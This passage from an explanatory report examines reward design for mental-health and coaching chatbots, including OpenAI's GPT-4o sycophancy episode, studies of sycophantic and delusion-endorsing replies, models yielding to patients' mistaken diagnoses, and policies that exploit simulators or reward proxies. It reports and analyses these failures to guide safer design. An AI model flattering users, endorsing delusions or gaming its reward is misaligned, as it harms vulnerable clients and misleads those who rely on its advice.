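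The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked useful separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the reward weights, so it is unclear whether the new reward outweighed the others, as the phase bonuses could in Galland and colleagues' design, or how much the ratings contributed to the change in the model's behavior.

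Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was partly circular because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier company statement that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

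OpenAI has since relied more on clinicians for mental-health conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the models' replies or rated their safety. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the resulting version of GPT-5. The middle columns show how often replies met the company's standards in deliberately difficult automated tests.

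| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users with possible signs | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings suggest a real but smaller improvement than the automated tests do, although the ratings and the tests compare the update with different models. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies. All these figures are about the model's replies, and none measures whether the people who received them got better.

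ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the small share for emotional reliance had stayed the same, it would have amounted to about 1.35 million people. That share is much smaller than the 2 per cent in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so harm confined to this group would barely affect an average rating.

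Transluce, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, also found progress in August 2026, when it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The following month, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that covers more ordinary difficulties as well as emergencies (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped to develop it.

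### How people respond to agreement

Experiments have now measured how much people like sycophantic chatbots and some of the consequences. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instructed GPT-4o to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. In one of their studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each version, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

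A longer study randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which easy agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or relying on unhealthy ways of coping. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and had stronger intentions to follow the advice. A reward based on any of these four answers would favour sycophancy.

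Participants in the sycophantic group were, however, slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being or in retention. About 84 per cent of chatbot users completed every session, but a $10 bonus for doing so makes this a poor guide to ordinary use.

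The participants were members of the public, not patients, and Ibrahim and colleagues created the sycophancy through instructions rather than by training on ratings. Their study therefore shows that approval and benefit can diverge, but not how sycophantic a system trained on approval would become.

People can also rate single replies from one source highly but prefer care from another. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 users and 23 licensed therapists rated chatbots' answers to real patients' questions as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. Both groups still preferred support from a human therapist. The chatbots' answers were longer and more positive in tone, so a system could learn these features from the ratings without providing better care.

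In medical conversations, sycophancy can change the advice itself. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models with simulated patients who held mistaken beliefs about their diagnosis. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5 per cent. Simply disagreeing with the model changed its diagnosis more often than most of the alternative beliefs did. A real patient might be pleased that the model gave way, and would then reward the mistaken diagnosis.

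Engagement can also be high in conversations that harm people. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI use, describes research by Moore and colleagues on conversations in which chatbots endorsed people's delusions or told them they had some grand significance. These replies were associated with longer, more engaged conversations. People who are deeper in a delusion may write more anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that the replies kept them talking. Even so, a reward for longer conversations would reinforce the chatbot's replies in them, including those that endorsed delusions.

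### A reward taken from facial expressions

A system can also respond to a client's mood without asking for a rating. Tamantini, Umbrico and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting virtual agent interaction style with reinforcement learning to enhance affective engagement*, built a virtual agent that reads out a 32-item questionnaire about readiness to change. For each item, the system chooses a neutral or an enthusiastic style, and a language model rephrases the question accordingly. A camera records the person's face until they answer, and a program labels the emotion in each frame. Happiness scores 0.76, surprise 0.40, a neutral face 0, anger −0.43, disgust −0.60, sadness −0.63 and fear −0.64. The reward for the turn is the average:

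R = (1/T) ΣV(eₜ)

Here T is the number of frames and V(eₜ) is the score of the emotion in frame t. From the second item onwards, the chosen style gets a success if R is at least as high as for the previous item, and a failure otherwise.

The system picks styles by Thompson sampling, a method for trying out options while increasingly favouring the ones that work. Each style has a count of successes, α, and a count of failures, β, both starting at 1. For every item, the program draws a random number for each style from a Beta distribution, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and average α ÷ (α + β). It then uses the style with the higher number. If the enthusiastic style has counts of 6 and 2 and the neutral style has 3 and 3, their draws average 0.75 and 0.5, so the program still sometimes picks the neutral style. As the counts grow, the draws vary less and the program picks the weaker style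 less often.

Comparing each turn with the last accounts for people whose faces are naturally less expressive, but it has odd results. Someone who looks sad throughout two consecutive items scores −0.63 both times, which counts as a success. It counts as a failure when someone smiles throughout one item and for half of the next, because their score drops from 0.76 to 0.38.

The reward would cause more trouble in therapy. The drinker in the earlier example might look sad when he admits that he is no use to his son the morning after drinking, and the system would record a failure at what may be the most useful moment of the session. Tamantini and colleagues' agent can change only the tone of its questions, so it can't do much harm. If it also chose the topics, it could learn to avoid painful ones.

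Ten of the study's 20 participants interacted with the agent, and the other ten filled in the questionnaire on an ordinary web form. By the end, the system favoured the enthusiastic style for three people, the neutral style for four and neither for three. The agent and web-form groups did not differ significantly in how pleasant they found the experience (p = .3).

A difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret anyway, because one talked to an agent and the other used a screen. To test the learning itself, the researchers would need to compare the agent with one that chose its style at random. The neutral style did have more successes with people who scored higher on psychoticism, a personality scale that covers impulsivity and nonconformity (r = .70, p = .04). But the researchers tested eight correlations in about ten people, so this could easily be chance. The study also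 didn't measure whether anyone changed their behaviour.

### What approval and continued use can still reveal

A client who dislikes a program and leaves after one session gets no benefit from the rest of it. Low ratings can therefore be a sign of real faults, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Agreement can also meet a need. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's views on using chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants disliked having a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation because they had no comparable support from people. One transgender participant described the search for affirming resources elsewhere as long and disheartening. Penalising all agreement would take away affirmation that these clients had good reason to want.

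People do not always prefer the warmer system. In a pilot study of exercise-coaching chatbots, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that participants typically rated a version without empathy as more enjoyable and satisfying than an empathetic one. The empathetic version also scored slightly lower for naturalness, which the researchers attribute to its longer replies and to its expressing empathy every time. Such ratings can help developers correct an irritating style, even if they are a poor measure of whether users exercise more.

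The working alliance may be a better reward. It consists of the client's and therapist's agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, and the bond between them. Psychotherapy researchers have repeatedly found that a stronger alliance is modestly associated with better outcomes. The woman who wants to stop exposure therapy might give reply B a thumbs-down and still say, at the end of the session, that the chatbot understands what she is trying to achieve. Asking about goals and tasks therefore leaves more room for the client and chatbot to disagree than asking for a rating of each reply.

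However, the alliance has some of the same weaknesses as change talk. Clients who are already improving may rate the relationship more highly, which may explain part of the correlation between alliance and outcome. Training could also strengthen the bond without improving the other parts of the alliance. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and that feeling could easily raise scores on an alliance questionnaire.

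Designers could limit flattery by not rewarding improvements in the therapeutic alliance beyond an adequate level. If clients rate the alliance from 1 to 5 and the reward stops rising at 4, a system gains nothing by flattering a client into raising a rating from 4 to 5, though it could still use flattery to reach 4.

Continued use is also hard to interpret as a reward, because a usage log looks the same whether a client left after losing her fear of door handles or after giving up on treatment. Briefly asking clients why they are leaving could separate the two cases, but those who leave in frustration may be the least likely to answer.

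## Using later outcomes and testing a reward before use

A phone call three months later can often show which clients recovered and which gave up, so designers can base the reward on what clients do after a conversation. Some systems that coach people to stop smoking or brush their teeth already learn this way, although their rewards measure steps towards health rather than health itself.

### Effort between sessions

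In *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) built a text-based coach called Sam for daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit. In each of five short sessions, Sam suggests a preparatory activity, such as ranking one's reasons for quitting, and tries to persuade the smoker to do it. Sam has five possible actions: citing experts, citing the views of similar people, linking the activity to the smoker's decision to quit, helping the smoker make an if-then plan, or adding no persuasion.

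The state comes from questions at the start of the session. To keep the learning problem small, the researchers chose three of ten questions and split the answers to each at the average, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the more elaborate versions, the questions covered whether doing the activity would be good, whether the smoker felt able to do it, and whether he knew why it was important.

Two to five days later, Sam asks how much effort the smoker put into the activity, from 0 to 10. If e is the answer and ē is the average answer, the reward is

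r = e/ē − 1 when e is below average

r = 1 − (10 − e)/(10 − ē) when e is above average

and an average answer earns 0. With an average of 5.5, an effort of 8 earns 0.56 and an effort of 3 loses 0.45. A smoker who promises to do the activity and then does nothing costs the system a full point, whereas a reward for change talk would have paid for the promise.

Sam randomly chose how to persuade people in the first two sessions. The researchers trained four versions of the policy on data from 516 people. The table shows the average effort people reported.

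| What the policy considered | Activity 1 (random) | Activity 2 (random) | Activity 3 (learned) | Activity 4 (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward only | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| Current state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| Current and future states | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| The same, favouring data from similar people | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

The largest rise, from 5.48 to 5.88, was about a seventh of a standard deviation. The analysis gave only a 39 per cent probability that the more elaborate versions raised effort more than the simpler ones. Albers and colleagues find the third version's late improvement somewhat encouraging. It was clearer among people who felt involved in the activities, but that comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

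Effort is still a proxy, since smokers reported it themselves and someone can work hard at listing reasons to quit and still go on smoking. A later study with 542 smokers measured something closer to the outcome by asking about smoking eight weeks after the last session. *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* reports that participants were smoking less than before the study, but they had done randomly chosen activities and there was no control group. The researchers tested the learned policy only in simulation. *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025) reports that, within five simulated interactions, the policy could build 91 per cent of the competencies that experts had named.

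### Brushing measured by a toothbrush

A sensor removes the need to trust what people report. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a reward for Oralytics, a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, the program decides whether to send an encouraging message. The toothbrush then supplies a quality score:

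Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the time spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 means the program earns no extra reward for getting people to brush longer. The score doesn't include whether people reach all their teeth, because the sensor recorded this in only about 82 per cent of sessions in a pilot study.

The program optimizes only for the next brushing session, so with this score alone it could learn to send so many messages that people stopped noticing them. The reward is therefore Q − C, where C is a penalty that applies only when the program sends a message. The researchers planned to subtract 100 points if the person had recently received messages more than about 80 per cent of the time, and another 100 if a person who usually brushes well had received them more than about half the time. Someone who brushes for 150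 seconds, 20 of them too hard, scores 130. If the program sends another message after a week of nearly constant messages, the reward drops to 30, or to −70 if that person usually brushes well.

Trella and colleagues tried many values for the two penalties in three simulated settings, and setting both to zero gave the worst results in all three. However, this result was partly built into the simulation, because simulated people became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the penalties. The real brushing data behind the simulation also came from people who had received no messages.

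Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial in which 79 dental patients used the app for 70 days each, between September 2023 and July 2024. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven patients. The servers also failed twice, affecting 23 and 24 people. When this happened, the app followed a schedule it had already downloaded. The team had set such fallback rules in advance so that nobody would have to improvise during the trial.

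To check whether the program had learned anything, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in a particular situation. They compared what the program appeared to learn in these simulations with what it had learned from patients. It had learned that evening messages helped people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning messages did not help people who already brushed well and used the app. Morning messages appeared to help some people who brushed poorly, but this looked like chance.

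None of this shows that the app improved brushing. All the participants received it, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes, so the trial had no comparison group.

### Delay and credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action produced a later result. It was fairly manageable for Sam because it made one choice about how to persuade and received one effort report for that choice. It is much harder after a 40-turn MI session, when the only signal is one report of the client's drinking.

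Even a delay of a few hours can make it unclear what caused an outcome. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, re-examined the Oralytics trial and found 1,808 half-days in which a person both received a message and brushed. In 47.6 per cent of them, the person had brushed before the message arrived. A reward for all brushing in the half-day would credit those messages with brushing they could not have caused.

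Randomisation limits this problem. If a program decides at random whether to send a message, people who brush early are equally common with and without a message. Messages that arrive after brushing then make the average benefit look smaller, but they don't create a false benefit. A therapy system could use the same method on one important decision per session. It might randomly either ask what the client likes about drinking or go straight to the client's reasons for cutting down, and then compare how much the two groups drink three months later. The comparison would be fair, but testing one decision at a time is slow.

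A reward measured too early can miss delayed benefits. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (Albers, Melo and colleagues, 2025), 679 smokers and vapers had a 20 per cent chance of receiving a message from a human coach between sessions with a chatbot. The message hardly changed the effort they put into their next activity (0.05 standard deviations), but people who had received one earlier put in more effort later (0.25 standard deviations). A system rewarded only for the next effort report would have learned to place almost no value on human messages.

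Instead of waiting for later outcomes, designers can ask clients to judge the conversation when it ends. Ștefan (2023), in *Dyadic Physical Activity Planning with a Virtual Coach*, did this for a coach that helps people plan walks. The coach aimed for satisfaction, commitment to the plan and confidence. In simulation, a policy that considered the person's situation brought 82 per cent of people to a state in which they were likely to commit, compared with 74 per cent for a fixed order of strategies. But in the MI studies, commitment voiced in a conversation failed to predict outcomes.

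### Clients who don't answer

Some people also don't complete the follow-up. In the first study of Sam, 521 of 922 eligible people reported on all their activities, even though the researchers paid participants for each part they completed. How a designer handles missing answers can determine which policy scores higher, as in this invented comparison of two policies with 100 clients each.

| | Gentle policy | Pushy policy |
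|---|---|---|
| Clients who answer at three months | 80 | 50 |
| Clients who say they drink less | 32 | 25 |
| Success among those who answer | 40% | 50% |
| Success if silence counts as no change | 32% | 25% |

If the reward ignores clients who don't respond to follow-up, training favours a pushy policy, which scores well partly by driving away the clients it fails to help. Counting non-responders as unchanged removes that incentive, but it penalises the system when a client has recovered and sees no reason to respond. A team could make a special effort to reach a random sample of non-responders and use their answers to estimate outcomes for the rest.

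People who take part may also differ from those who don't. In *Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention*, 230 of the 624 people offered chat support interacted with the counsellor. They were more likely than the others to intend to quit within 30 days and to have tried to quit before. A policy that learned only from such people might work poorly for more reluctant people.

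### How many clients a check needs

Few teams could collect enough outcomes to train a dialogue policy on them alone. A more modest use is to check whether the quick reward still predicts the outcome. The number of clients, n, needed to detect a correlation r with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it exists), at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, is roughly

n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

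The correlation between the proportion of change talk and outcomes is .16, which gives a z of 0.161 and an n of about 300. If only 57 per cent of clients complete the follow-up, as in the study of Sam, the team has to recruit about 540.

That number would be enough to establish the link under one policy, but the greater worry is that training will break it. To detect a fall from .16 to zero, the team would need outcomes from about 600 clients before training and another 600 after. By comparison, Galland and colleagues' test with people had 56 participants.

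### Several rewards at once

A designer who distrusts any single measure can combine several, usually as a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Equal weights rarely give the parts of a reward equal influence. If a designer gives the same weight to a counselling-quality rating between 0 and 1 and a count of change statements that can reach 40, the count can add 40 times as much to the reward as the highest possible rating.

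| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling quality | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Change statements | 10 | 12 |
| Total with weights of 0.5 | 5.45 | 6.15 |
| Total after dividing the count by 40 | 0.575 | 0.30 |

Session B scores higher in the first comparison because it has two more statements, even though its counselling is much worse. Putting both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 reverses the result, although this changes only the units.

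In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write a single reflection in reply to a client's message. The reward combined three automatic scores, for reflection quality, fluency and coherence with the client's message, and a program adjusted their weights during training.

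In DynaOpt, a second program either raises the weight of one of the three rewards or leaves all three unchanged. The language model trains for a while with these weights, and the second program then measures how much the three scores have improved on separate examples. It becomes more likely to repeat choices that were followed by improvement. A variant, C-DynaOpt, also uses the current weights and scores to make each choice.

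The table compares these methods against equal weighting and against two methods that train on one reward at a time. The figures are percentage changes from the same model before reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs. The first three columns show the rewards. The last two show avoidance of the client's exact words and variety of language, which were not rewarded.

| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Avoiding copying | Variety |
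|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in rotation | −5.0 | +11.4 | +5.5 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| One reward at a time, chosen by a program | −3.0 | +9.5 | +5.4 | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Equal weights | +4.5 | +8.1 | +5.4 | −6.3 | −0.2 |
| DynaOpt | +7.8 | +7.0 | +5.0 | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| C-DynaOpt | +6.1 | +8.7 | +5.0 | −5.8 | −0.5 |

Adjusting the weights produced the best reflections by this measure, and two MI experts who rated a sample of 100 replies put the methods in roughly the same order. But the experts gave DynaOpt an average of only 32 on a scale where 0 is no reflection, 50 a simple one and 100 a complex one, while the automatic scorer gave it 73.5. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but an average below the score for a simple reflection is poor. Min and colleagues advise against using their models with clients.

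The last two columns fell under every method. If two replies score the same for reflection, fluency and coherence, every possible set of weights gives them the same total, even if one just repeats the client's words. The same is true of two therapy sessions with equal scores, even if one client then drinks less and the other stops coming. The reward can reflect that difference only if the designer also measures those later outcomes.

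*EMORL* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model for each reward, then searches for the best weights for combining the models' internal representations. On counsellor reflections, training took about 17,500 examples and under two hours, less than the comparison methods needed, and performance was comparable but not clearly better. A clinic could use this approach to change the balance between, say, empathy and fluency without retraining the models, though it could only choose among the rewards already included.

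The choice of weights can also affect who gets help. When Albers, Melo and colleagues used their data to decide which smokers should receive scarce human messages, a policy that maximised total effort favoured people who were already doing well and wanted the messages. Giving priority to those who were struggling helped a different group but lowered total effort. Similarly, a therapy system with an outcome-based reward can improve its average by concentrating on clients who are easy to help.

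### Limits that points cannot override

A weighted sum lets points for one thing offset harm in another, so some requirements belong outside it. Someone who drinks heavily every day can have seizures if they stop abruptly, yet a client who says "I'm stopping tonight" would earn the system 5 points and possibly a 200-point planning bonus. Whatever the reward, fixed rules could make the system advise medical help before it discusses any such plan, and hand the conversation to a person if the client mentions suicide.

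Such rules take up staff time and interrupt people who are in no danger. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves a crisis, and a detector catches 95 per cent of crises but also flags 5 per cent of other conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would catch about 48 crises, miss two or three, and wrongly flag about 500 other conversations. Staff would have to check 11 or 12 flagged conversations to find each real crisis.

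A second kind of limit restricts the acts the policy can choose in each phase. If "giving a solution" were unavailable until the planning phase, the version of Galland and colleagues' system that offered solutions at every turn could not have learned to do so. But a client who arrives ready to quit smoking and asks about nicotine patches would have to talk about his feelings first, unless the rules made an exception for direct questions. The limit also fails whenever the program misjudges the phase.

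Designers can instead penalise a policy for straying from what human counsellors do. For dialogue acts, the usual penalty is

β × Σ π(a) ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a))

where π(a) is the policy's chance of choosing act a, π₀(a) is the human counsellors' chance in the same situation, and β sets the strength. Suppose counsellors ask a leading question in 5 per cent of turns and an open question in the rest. If a leading question earns 5 points and an open one averages 1, an unrestricted policy would ask nothing but leading questions. With β set at 5, the best trade-off between points and penalty is to ask them in about 10 per cent of turns.

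Penalising the system for departing from what counsellors do keeps it close to the conditions under which researchers measured the link between client speech and drinking. The penalty can also stop the system from improving on human practice, and it encourages the system to copy counsellors' bad habits as well as their good ones. A team would need enough transcripts to estimate what counsellors do in each situation. Min and colleagues used a penalty of this form, but theirs measured distance from their own model before reinforcement learning.

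Finally, a team can stop training when a measure outside the reward starts to fall. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the 0.32-point fall in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment. Detecting a fall this small takes many ratings. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point across conversations, the difference between two averages of 50 conversations has a standard error of 0.2, so a fall of 0.32 could still be chance. A cautious team would wait for a second fall or collect more ratings. It should also hold back another measure to evaluate the chosen checkpoint, because picking the checkpoint with the best score inflates that score.

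### Testing the ±5 table

A team could run a series of tests on Galland and colleagues' reward table before using it with clients, starting with the easiest test that might expose a fault.

The first test is to vary the weights. The team could train the system with the original table, with no deduction for sustain talk, with phase bonuses a tenth as large, and with no phase bonuses. Training each version from three random starts would take 12 runs and about 224,000 simulated conversations. If the system asks what clients like about drinking only when the deduction is absent, the −5 deduction is causing it to avoid the subject. Trella and colleagues tested the penalties in their toothbrushing reward in a similar way. Galland and colleagues reported no such test in their 2025 paper.

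Next, somebody should read the highest-scoring conversations for each type of client. Twenty per type would probably be enough to notice a counsellor who collects three bonuses for one plan, or a client who agrees with everything. These problems don't show up in an average score, and the reading takes a day or two. Baldo and colleagues automated part of this check during training.

The team then keeps the policy fixed and changes the simulated client, running it on another language model and making its resistance more realistic. If the trained policy beats a prompted model with the original client but loses with the new one, it has probably learned to exploit the first simulator. Long and colleagues did this when they tested their coach with three unfamiliar clients, and Abulimiti and colleagues did something close to this when they compared four language models.

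In the fourth test, professional MI coders would rate a mix of transcripts from the trained system, the prompted model and human counsellors, without knowing the source of each. If the sessions with the highest reward scores get mediocre ratings, the reward needs to change before any client uses the system. Min and colleagues' expert ratings come closest to this test, but they cover single replies rather than whole sessions.

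Only a trial with follow-up can test whether the trained system changes how much clients drink. The team would randomly assign clients to the trained system, to the same system with a prompted model choosing the acts, or to a waiting list, and measure their drinking months later. Without the prompted group, the team couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the training or from having any chatbot to talk to.

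The policy should stay fixed during the trial. If it keeps learning from everyone's data, one client's results affect how the system treats later clients. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that statistical methods that assume independent participants are generally invalid in that case.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose training raises the proportion of change talk by one standard deviation and the correlation of .16 is entirely causal. The expected improvement in drinking is then 0.16 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 610 clients in each of the two groups.

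Some reward-driven health systems have reached randomised trials. Patient Care Online's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* describes a trial of more than three years in which researchers randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes either to an app that uses reinforcement learning or to programmes led by human coaches. A randomised trial of Oralytics is under way. Its registry entry, UCLA's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, describes a plan to follow 230 adults over 19 weeks, with brushing, measured by the toothbrush, as the main outcome. With 115 people in each group, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations if nobody drops out.

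Early results from 20 participants concern only the timing of messages. Gullapalli and colleagues report that 59 per cent of the scheduled times fell within three hours before the person brushed, compared with 49 per cent of the times participants had supplied themselves. In this version, the program learns only when to send each message, and whether to send it is decided by coin toss. If brushing improves, the trial will support the app as a whole, but it won't test the reward that Trella and colleagues designed for deciding whether a message was worth sending.
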